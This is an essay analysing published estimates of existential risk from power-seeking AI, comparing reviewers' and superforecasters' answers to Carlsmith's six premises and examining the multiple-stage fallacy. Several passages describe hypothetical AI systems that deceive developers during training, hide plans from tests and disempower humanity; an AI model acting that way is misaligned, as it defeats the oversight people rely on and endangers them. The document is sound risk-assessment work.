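Reviewers can also reach similar totals while disagreeing widely about the premises. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both estimate 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 (10%) but would almost certainly do great damage (95%) if developers built them and alignment proved difficult. Anonymous 1 thinks the systems are very likely by then (90%) but puts the conditional chance of great damage at only 10%, because they expect warning shots and corrections to prevent it. Evidence that APS systems were coming soon would raise Wallace's estimate a lot but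 barely change Anonymous 1's.

Garfinkel's and Lifland's estimates show how ordinary disagreements about premises can produce a very large disagreement about the total risk when the probabilities are multiplied. Garfinkel reached 0.4% in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and Lifland reached 30% in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Garfinkel | Lifland | Lifland's answer divided by Garfinkel's | Lifland's running product divided by Garfinkel's |
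|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 30% | 65% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 75% | 5.0 | 12 |
| High-impact failures | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 22 |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 80% | 2.7 | 59 |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 1.3 | 74 |

Lifland gives every premise a higher probability than Garfinkel does, typically by a factor of about two, and doubling six times gives a factor of 64. They disagree most about alignment, but if Garfinkel adopted Lifland's 75% for that premise and kept his other answers, his total would rise only to 2%, still one-fifteenth of Lifland's.

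### Reasons for the low estimates

Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of his answers on alignment and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other four figures, his total would have been 0.7% instead of 0.00002%. He had doubts about instrumental convergence and was sceptical that any loss of human power would be permanent. But his answer of 0.1% on alignment means odds of 999 to 1 against, and a gap in the opposing argument isn't enough to justify that much confidence.

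Garfinkel named alignment as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He accepted that, for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would involve harmful ways of gaining power, but he doubted that training would give a system such an objective. Suppose developers penalise a system for anything close to violence, and also for walking through a door marked as a fire exit. Training includes only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that particular door and later walks through other fire exits. Its objectives are faulty, but it still rates violence as very bad and will not hurt anyone to get what it wants.

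He also thinks a helpful assistant is a very long way from a system that can conquer the world. A system that learned only by trial and error would have to make many clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation along the way, and people would have to keep rewarding those attempts. He gives little weight to the example of power-hungry humans, because violence was often advantageous during human evolution, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for it.

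Garfinkel considers it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or a pair of exploding trousers. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Trousers almost never explode. Someone could make them explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would do this by accident.

Carlsmith liked the comparison, but he worries more about deceptive systems that behave well during training than about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour. A system that can plan might later do things that nobody rewarded. Garfinkel agrees that planning could raise the risk, since developers might not see what a system was considering, but says he is confused about how much. They disagree mostly about what training does to a system's objectives, and the examples on both sides are largely imaginary.

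Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment and high-impact failures. His lower total comes from longer timelines, a lower chance of disempowerment, and a lower chance that disempowerment would be catastrophic. With Carlsmith's timelines, his total would have been about 1.3%.

Aschenbrenner expects people to stop dangerous systems because those systems will have many rivals. He says competition keeps even China in check, although it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and, in his view, very bad objectives. People defending themselves against an AI would have advanced AI tools of their own, and they could also stop chip shipments or destroy data centres. He thinks a takeover would need either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

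Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can still take part in it. For example, systems that each maximise clicks on a different website might keep one another in check while humans lost all influence. He also thinks it is obvious why many systems might be misaligned at once. If nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

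This dispute also affects Aschenbrenner's 50% estimate for catastrophe. He argues that if people can stop any system they seriously object to, the ones that do take over will probably be fairly harmless, such as an AI that maximises economic output and neglects opera. Carlsmith thinks most disempowerment would happen because people could not prevent it, so there would be no reason to expect mild objectives. Aschenbrenner also argues that AI systems might end up with better values than humans, because evolution was a crude process and still produced human morality. Carlsmith doubts that training a system to maximise clicks would do the same.

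Wallace, who gives a low figure for timelines, is also more hopeful about alignment. He suspects that understanding an AI's goals is closely tied to knowing how to build an APS system at all, and he doubts that developers will teach goals through anything as crude as training data. Tarsney, whose total is close to Carlsmith's, is somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures. He also thinks that in some cases of disempowerment, humans ought to have handed over power anyway.

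### Reasons for the high estimates

Lifland gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for timelines and catastrophe but higher ones for the four premises between them. One of his main reasons is the number of people who may eventually be able to build APS systems. The world has to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and one careful company is not enough to achieve that. He thinks people easily underestimate this difficulty when they picture a particular system and ask whether it will take over. His 30% estimate covers only the route that the six premises describe, and he puts the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

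Kokotajlo expected APS systems much sooner than Carlsmith did. In a discussion of the reviews, he put the chance by 2030 at 50%, while Carlsmith put it at about 20%. Both expected language models to keep improving with scale for some time, but Carlsmith was less sure that this would produce APS systems. Their estimates for 2070 were closer, at 77% for Kokotajlo and 65% for Carlsmith, and using Kokotajlo's figure would raise Carlsmith's original risk estimate only from 5% to 6%.

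Kokotajlo disagrees more with Carlsmith about what happens afterwards. He puts the probability of disempowerment at 95%, because he thinks the world could easily fail to get useful warning shots and would respond badly to any it did get. Changing only Carlsmith's 40% to 95% would raise the original estimate to 12%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave probabilities for the shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, which leaves out the incentives premise and combines the last three. His figures of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%, which he thought a little low. Most of his hope came from the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected, and he would have given much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

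He argued for short timelines because AI had probably advanced further since 1970 than it still had to go, and because critics could no longer name clear obstacles. Fifteen years earlier they had pointed to image recognition and Go, and machines could now do both. Carlsmith was sympathetic but objected that people might not understand the problem well enough to name the obstacles.

Soares gave alignment difficulty a 95% probability without assuming that the problem is extraordinarily hard. It only has to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He expects people to behave badly in that period. In one of his examples, developers discover that an AI is planning to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stop appearing in their tests, and carry on. He cites the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence of this kind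 of incompetence.

Carlsmith thinks developers who found such a plan would be far more alarmed. He also expects researchers to have years to learn from weaker systems, and thinks society's tendency to overreact to new technology could help.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Soares believes that intelligence alone could give a system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. The system might, for example, design microscopic machines that spread into people's blood and kill them all at the same moment. An AI that could do only 90% of the design work would not have 90% of that effect, so he does not expect danger to grow smoothly with ability. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of aeroplanes, which at first flew only hundreds of feet and took years of improvement before any could cross the Atlantic.

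Carlsmith attributes his disagreement with Soares to giving more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, including alignment, the speed of progress and the competence of society. He therefore has real doubts about many premises to which Soares gives more than 90%, and multiplying his lower probabilities together produces a lower overall estimate.

### Combining the twelve estimates

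The mean of the twelve overall estimates is about 17%, and the median is just under 3%, counting "under 0.001%" as 0.001% and "over 77%" as 77%. Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates make up 70% of the sum of all twelve. Without the two lowest and two highest estimates, the mean falls to about 7% and the median does not change.

The geometric mean (the twelfth root of the product of all twelve figures) is about 1%. It is more sensitive to very low answers than the ordinary mean is. If Thorstad had said 0.2% rather than 0.00002%, the geometric mean would have more than doubled, while the ordinary mean would have risen by less than 0.02 percentage points.

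Multiplying the median answers to the six premises gives about 9%, three times the median of the reviewers' own totals. The medians are 70%, 80%, 57.5%, 65%, 50% and 85%, leaving out missing answers and Soares's differently conditioned ones. A single very low answer is enough to make one reviewer's total small, but it has little effect on the median for that premise.

The right summary depends on why the reviewers disagree. If a reader thinks that one of the twelve has the right probability but has no idea which, the reader's own probability should be the mean, 17%, because a person's probability for a single event averages over everything they are uncertain about. The same reasoning works with unequal weights. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that Soares has the right figure can't consistently go below about 4%, even if the other eleven estimates are close to zero.

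The median is more sensible if the reviewers are judging roughly the same evidence and making errors, since an extreme answer may be a large error. A reader who has followed the arguments can do better than either by giving more weight to the reviewers whose reasons are sound.

### The superforecaster project

Open Philanthropy also wanted people with proven forecasting records to assess the argument, so it hired Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $231,000. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

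Twenty-one superforecasters, some with expertise in AI, reviewed the report between August and October 2022. They filled in almost the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers and at first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added forecasts there too. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

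| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the earlier reviewers | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They gave a much lower probability that a failure would do a trillion dollars of damage, but because they started from a higher figure, their product after that premise was still close to his, at about 10% against 13.5%.

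The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith about whether damage on this scale would grow into permanent disempowerment. He puts the chance at 40%, and they put it at 5%. The earlier reviewers' median is 50%, so the superforecasters are far below them too.

The superforecasters' median answers for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median answer for the overall risk is 1%. Such a gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people answer two premises with 10% and 100%, 100% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, which gives a product of 1%, but their own totals are 10%, 10% and 1%, with a median of 10%. Multiplying the medians gives too low a figure for the superforecasters, as in this example, but it gave too high a figure for the earlier reviewers.

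Very small answers were also hard to record. Good Judgment's data initially listed one person as answering 0.01% to several questions, but Carlsmith thought the written review supported entries such as "less than 0.5%", or no answer. After discussion with Good Judgment, he changed those entries in the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts.

In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which excludes catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2070. This is higher than their 1% estimate for 2070, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require all six premises. The 1% alone leaves out much of the risk they saw after 2070.

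They also put the chance of AGI at 40%, half the 80% they gave for APS systems by the same year. The two estimates can be consistent, because an APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

### How Carlsmith responded

By the time the final results came in, Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%, so the superforecasters' overall figure was at most a tenth of his. He lowered his confidence only slightly.

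He had read the superforecasters' written arguments and found them unpersuasive. He was also unsure how much to trust their estimates without persuasive arguments, particularly on long-range questions, where their track record is less informative. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think AI is less risky than he does.

Carlsmith himself points out a weakness in relying on the written arguments. Two people can know the same considerations and weigh them differently, and successful forecasters may be especially good at weighing them. That skill would show up in their numbers even if their written explanations were unremarkable.

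He also accepted that the superforecasters' low estimates should make him less confident, since high ones would have made him more confident. How much less depended on what he had expected beforehand, and he thought he would probably have predicted low numbers. He grouped the result with other evidence that made him more sceptical of his own view, such as the fact that markets and academic economists do not seem to expect explosive growth from AI.

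Carlsmith compares his position to that of some experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together to discuss several global risks. The organisers hoped that discussion and prizes would lead the two groups to agree, but on most of the risks they did not, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One participant told Carlsmith that there had been barely any argument in his group and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the case in depth. If so, the groups' continued disagreement is weak evidence about what careful discussion can achieve.

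The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to find out what drove the disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Carlsmith was least willing to defer to the superforecasters on the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because that is largely an ethical question and a good forecasting record does not make someone an authority on ethics. This is reasonable, but the disagreement over that premise explains little of the gap between his overall estimate and theirs. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

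## The multiple-stage fallacy and correlated stages

Kokotajlo thought the product of his own six answers was too low, and he partly blamed the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk group, coined the term for arguments that list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a middling probability, and multiply them to get a small number. He objects that people can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including ones that then happen. His main example comes from American politics.

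### Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver wrote that Trump would have to survive the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

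By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets put it at 75%, roughly the product of an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention.

Trump won the nomination. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

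Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. The gap in March is better evidence, because Silver's figures also implied how likely Trump would be to win if he got that far. Still, the gap doesn't measure Silver's error exactly. In August, Silver had to consider every way Trump might get through four stages, including barely surviving them, while traders in March knew how he had done it.

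Raising the combined probability of the last two stages to 75% would have increased Silver's original estimate only from 1.6% to 4.7%, because most of the pessimism was in the first four stages. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that people could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. By January he had lasted long enough for the party's rules to work in his favour, and by early February his nomination was almost inevitable. On this account, getting through the early stages greatly improved his chances in the later ones.

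### Yudkowsky's three errors

Yudkowsky's entry on an online reference site, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, describes three errors, which have different remedies.

**Conditioning too weakly.** Some people mistakenly multiply unconditional probabilities. Others know that each probability should assume the earlier stages have happened, but don't change their minds enough when they imagine this. Someone who only supposes that Trump has won four times tends to keep their old picture of him and his party's voters, even though watching it happen would make them revise the whole picture. Yudkowsky suspects Silver revised too little when he estimated the last two stages.

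People's estimates tend towards the middle of the scale, and those who have read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to say 95% or 99%. But long chains often need such figures. If an outcome with a true probability of 90% has 24 stages, the stages must average 99.6%. A forecaster who gives each stage 95% will estimate the outcome at 29%. This error can occur even when the stages are independent, so conditioning each stage more carefully on the earlier ones would not fix it. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding stages.

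**Ignoring routes that skip a stage.** An outcome may not require every listed stage. Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place. Yudkowsky seems to have added this example later. In March 2016 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quoted a version in which Yudkowsky said that this error did not appear to have played a critical role in Silver's forecast. Whether Trump skipped the sixth stage also depends on how it is defined. If he only had to avoid losing at the convention, he passed it, and the forecaster should have given it a probability near 100%, assuming Trump already had enough delegates.

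The first two errors make the product wrong, while the third leaves it correct, but only as a lower bound on the probability of the outcome.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether, since even Silver could not make it work. The three errors don't justify going that far, because people can correct each one and still multiply the stages.

### A worked example with two possible worlds

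Stages are correlated if the truth of one changes the probability of another. An extreme example is a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of ten heads in a row is 50%, because if the first toss lands heads, the rest must too. Multiplying the 50% chance of heads for each of the ten tosses would wrongly give about one in a thousand.

Most cases are less extreme. Suppose a project has to pass five stages, and a forecaster thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the favourable world the project has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and in the unfavourable one it has a 30% chance. Within either world, the stages are independent. The overall probability of passing any single stage is therefore 60%, the average of the two, and multiplying the five 60% probabilities together gives about 8%.

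However, a project that passes the first stage is probably in the favourable world. Out of 200 such projects, 100 in each world, 90 would pass in the favourable world and 30 in the unfavourable one. So 90 of the 120 survivors, or 75%, are in the favourable world. Their chance of passing the second stage is:

75% × 90% + 25% × 30% = 75%.

The same calculation gives the later probabilities.

| Stage | Credence in the favourable world before this stage | Probability of passing, given the earlier stages | Correct running product | Running product with 60% at every stage |
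|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% | 8% |

The correct answer is 30%, almost four times the naive one. Averaging the chances of passing all five stages in the favourable world (59%) and the unfavourable one (0.2%) gives the same result.

The chain rule works here. The forecaster who got 8% used the wrong conditional probabilities because they kept treating the two worlds as equally likely, no matter how many stages the project had passed.

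Revising these probabilities in the right direction may not be enough. A forecaster who raised them only to 65%, 70%, 75% and 75% after the first stage would get 15%, half the correct answer. Those figures all look reasonable, and the forecaster could truthfully say they were conditional.

The error grows with the number of stages. With ten stages, the correct answer is 17%, while multiplying 60% ten times gives 0.6%. The error also depends on how different the two worlds are. If the chances at each stage were 65% and 55%, the correct answer for five stages would be 8.3%, only slightly more than the naive 7.8%. A critic who points out that stages are correlated therefore also has to argue that the correlation is strong enough to matter.

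### When one success makes the next less likely

Correlation can also make the naive product too high, as with the two aces. In a forecast, this can happen when passing one stage is evidence that a later stage is less likely to be passed. Suppose an engineering team repairs three faults in a row, but discovers each one only after it has caused trouble. This record suggests that the team doesn't see faults coming. If the next fault would be fatal and the team has to prevent it, the three successful repairs are a reason for pessimism.

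The same event can give a forecaster reasons both to raise and to lower the probability of a later stage. In Carlsmith's argument, an AI failure that did a trillion dollars of damage would suggest that the systems were more dangerous than many people had thought, which raises the probability of disempowerment. But it could also frighten governments into restricting the systems, which would reduce the risk. The forecaster has to judge which effect is larger.

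### Correlated events, errors and opinions

The claim that stages are correlated may refer to events in the world, one person's mistakes, or a pattern in many people's answers.

Events can be dependent because one causes another or because they share a cause. In the two-world example, the shared cause is the kind of world the project is in. Correct conditional probabilities fully account for this dependence.

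A person's errors in estimating probabilities can be correlated even if the events are independent, and errors in the same direction compound when the estimates are multiplied. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives examples of general beliefs that could cause such errors. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life may give high probabilities both to alignment being hard and to AI taking over. Someone who thinks society rarely resists powerful incentives may expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly.

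If these general beliefs are wrong, the probabilities that rest on them will be too high, so shared errors can also make the product too high. The post argues that in practice people nearly always underestimate the dependence. Its author thinks this matters more than neglecting alternative routes, which critics mention more often, but says there is little good evidence that the method generally gives low answers.

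Answers to different premises can also be correlated across people. The post's author compared the Carlsmith reviewers' answers for all 15 possible pairs of premises. For 13 of the pairs, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability. The author warns readers to put almost no trust in this result because there were few reviewers, some of Soares's answers were guesses based on his combined figures, and the 15 comparisons were not independent.

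Even a clear pattern of this kind would not show that any reviewer had made a mistake. Lifland gave every premise a higher probability than Garfinkel did, but both could have conditioned correctly given their own views of AI.

The pattern does matter to a reader who is unsure which of them to believe. If the reader thinks that one of the two is right and gives each an even chance, the correct probability is the average of their totals, 0.4% and 30%, which is 15%. Averaging their answers premise by premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.9%. This is too low because each premise that comes true should make the reader trust Lifland more, so the reader's later conditional probabilities should move towards his.

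### Learning to trust a rival view

*Multiple stages of fallacy* relies mainly on a similar argument. People usually make these estimates because somebody else thinks the outcome is likely. If the early stages come true, that is evidence for the other person's view, so a forecaster who imagines them coming true should trust that view more when estimating the remaining stages.

This is hard to do because the forecaster may not know why the other view makes better predictions. The post compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. The trader had unrelated reasons for the three bets and has learned nothing about Boeing, but would still be sensible to hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing on Thursday.

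The two-world calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a sceptic thinks each of five stages has a 30% probability, but gives a 10% chance to a rival view on which each has a 90% probability. Each stage then has an overall probability of 36%, and multiplying five of these gives 0.6%. The correct probability of all five is 6%, ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the rival view. If the first four stages happened, the sceptic's credence in the rival view should rise from 10% to 90%.

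But a stage coming true favors one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises a higher combined probability than he did, so those premises coming true would do little to discredit the superforecasters.

The post also gives a formal version, which uses a logical inductor. This is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a reasonably fast computer program produces an endless list of statements ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, which are consistent with the reasoner's basic theory. If Pₙ is the reasoner's probability at step n, then

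Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and ... and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the reasoner supposes that the first n statements are true, it becomes almost certain of the next one as n grows, because it learns to trust the program that produces them. This holds even if the statements do not logically imply one another and the reasoner would otherwise have doubted the next one.

The theorem supports the general idea, but it describes what happens in the long run, and forecasts have only a few stages. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a view on which every stage is certain to succeed, and a 99% chance to one on which each stage is an independent coin toss. Their credence in the first view should be only 24% after five successes, but 91% after ten. So a forecaster can't use the theorem to work out how much to raise the fifth or sixth probability in a chain.

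### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

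Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his cryonics company would probably fail if society collapsed, so he estimated its chance of failing only for cases in which society survived. He had also tried to imagine what later stages would be like if the earlier ones had gone well. He thought computing was unlikely to be too expensive to simulate his brain, because a society able to scan his brain would very probably have cheap and powerful computers.

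He accepted that nobody can fully imagine having watched a series of surprising events, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that an earlier version of his estimate, which he had since corrected, had too many categories for "other" problems. Together, these had a 75% chance of stopping him from being revived.

He could think of no other route to revival that would change his estimate much. Doctors might revive his body directly instead of scanning his brain, but he gave this less than a 0.1% chance because the preservation chemicals are so toxic. He also wasn't looking for reasons to be sceptical, since he had wanted cryonics to work, had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

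This is a good answer to the charge that he multiplied unconditional probabilities, but it can't show that he conditioned strongly enough. A forecaster who revises too little will also believe that their figures are conditional.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. He pointed out that two bad examples don't show that it usually fails, and that businesses use it all the time to estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. He said these estimates are much better than guessing the final share directly.

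The comparison is of limited help for AI. A business can measure the conditional probability directly by counting how many of the people who opened an account went on to buy something. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such counts, so they have to imagine the earlier stages, which is where Yudkowsky expects them to go wrong.

Others have answered Yudkowsky by joking about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. They accept that people estimate conditional probabilities badly and treat optional stages as necessary. But some readers remember only the name of the fallacy and dismiss any argument with many steps. A critic should instead identify which probability is too low or which stage the outcome doesn't need.

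### The dispute over a five-stage estimate of AI doom

A recent dispute about the fallacy shows how difficult this can be. It began when Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Adelstein named five things that could prevent that outcome and gave each a probability, assuming the others had not worked.

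| What could prevent the catastrophe | Probability that it does | Probability that it does not | Running probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People shut them down after near misses | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

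Adelstein doesn't find 2.6% reassuring, because he thinks it means a person is much more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident. But he considers the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares unjustified. He thinks current training seems to produce friendly systems, and he expects researchers to find further methods, partly with help from AI. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, he thinks people would probably react as they did to nuclear energy after Chernobyl. He gives a smaller chance that even a superintelligence would lack the technology to kill everyone, or could not develop it in secret.

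Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply all the probabilities that an argument depends on. His own figures were conditional, and he thought his case differed from Silver's because Trump would very likely pass the remaining stages once he had passed the first three, while researchers would still have a good chance of finding another way to make AI safe even if ordinary training failed.

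In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Adelstein of all three of the errors Yudkowsky identified. Adelstein had written that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms thinks this is how people end up with middling numbers. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year they know nothing about. This person will conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. The example also shows that the fallacy can produce pessimism when someone divides survival into stages.

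Harms's best objection is that Adelstein double counts reasons for optimism across the two alignment stages. By the third stage, Adelstein is supposed to be assuming that ordinary training has failed. Yet one of his reasons for optimism there is that developers can use reinforcement learning, a standard part of that training, to shape what AI systems want. Other reasons, such as reading a system's written reasoning to look for dangerous plans, also appear in his case for the second stage. Harms suggests combining the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which is what Adelstein's figures imply. This makes it easier to see how optimistic those figures are.

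Adelstein also gives 70% to both stages, although the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose alignment is either easy, in which case each approach has a 95% chance of working, or hard, in which case each has a 20% chance, and that the two approaches are otherwise independent. A 70% chance for the first approach then implies a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy. If that approach fails, the chance that alignment is easy falls to 11%, and the second approach has only a 28% chance of working. Using 28% instead of 70% for the third stage would make Adelstein's final estimate 6.2%.

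These figures are illustrative. The second approach could have a better chance than the first because researchers would have more time or more capable AI to help them. But Adelstein needs a reason like this to keep his estimate at 70%, and several of his reasons are about methods that have already failed by that stage.

Harms also thinks 60% is far too high for the fourth stage. It would require five steps: an AI does something frightening, people notice, they work together to stop it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. He points out that if each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five succeeding is only about one in three. He adds that Chernobyl didn't lead countries to close every nuclear power plant. He thinks governments would be more likely to take over AI research and race one another.

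He borrowed the 80% calculation from Adelstein's review, but it is open to his own criticism. A world that notices a frightening AI and unites against it probably takes the danger seriously, which makes it more likely to impose a lasting ban. If the five steps are correlated in this way, one in three is too low. Even if Adelstein accepted that figure, his original estimate would rise only to about 4.3%.

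Harms's argument about the last stage is stronger. If nobody has managed to align the AI or shut it down, it might not need to work in secret, and it could have money, human helpers and access to laboratories. Adelstein had already raised the probability that such an AI could succeed from 70% to 80%, after learning that AI models could probably run on a personal computer. But even raising it to 100% would increase his total only to 3.2%.

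Some of the missing routes have a larger effect. Harms mentions people using AI to build biological weapons, a single rogue system in a world of mostly safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence through economic competition. Adelstein had limited the 2.6% to misaligned AI and separately gave a probability of about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, for a total of more than 10%. He therefore accounted for misuse, but a reader who takes 2.6% as his estimate of all existential risk from AI will greatly underestimate his total.

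A weak point in Harms's criticism was its focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* suggested that Adelstein was using the name loosely for all the ordinary alignment methods companies now use, and Harms agreed that he should have considered this. This broader reading makes Adelstein's second stage more plausible because it covers more methods, but it makes the third stage harder to defend because all of those methods must already have failed by then.

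Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, had also challenged Adelstein about the fallacy in a February 2026 episode, *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. He later praised Harms for identifying the problems with particular stages, which he said he had not managed to do in the debate. Another commenter replied that a conclusion that depends on many conditions can still be improbable, even if the calculation is called a fallacy. For example, someone is very unlikely both to win the lottery and to be struck by lightning.

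The EA Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error: someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. Even if ten routes with a 10% chance each are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%, not the 100% you get by adding them. If the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is only 18%. Adelstein's estimate is open to this objection because his five stages are also five ways for humanity to be safe, and so is any argument that AI is dangerous because many different things could go wrong.

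Harms would replace the five stages with two: whether people build superintelligence, which a warning shot might prevent, and whether things turn out well if they do. This would avoid double counting between the alignment stages, but a forecaster would have to directly estimate the answer to a very complicated question. Adelstein's figures imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if somebody builds superintelligence. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom in that case below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. With the illustrative 28% for better alignment methods, Adelstein's figure would rise to 6.9%.

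## Does the six-premise estimate come out too low?

Critics have given three reasons why Carlsmith's original 5% estimate may be too low. Some of his premises have common causes, so he may have treated them as more independent than they are. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. Finally, he describes catastrophe as the outcome that needs many conditions, but survival may need just as many.

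A suspicion about the arithmetic underlies all three. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up with an estimate near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for the six premises in the main report and 12.5% for the three in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this effect.

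Soares tried the test on himself. His figures for the three-premise version multiply to 77%. The figures he quickly put on all six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Garfinkel, at the other end of the range, was surprised that his six answers gave 0.4%, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of premises might have biased his answer downwards, and Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to the same worry about his own estimate.

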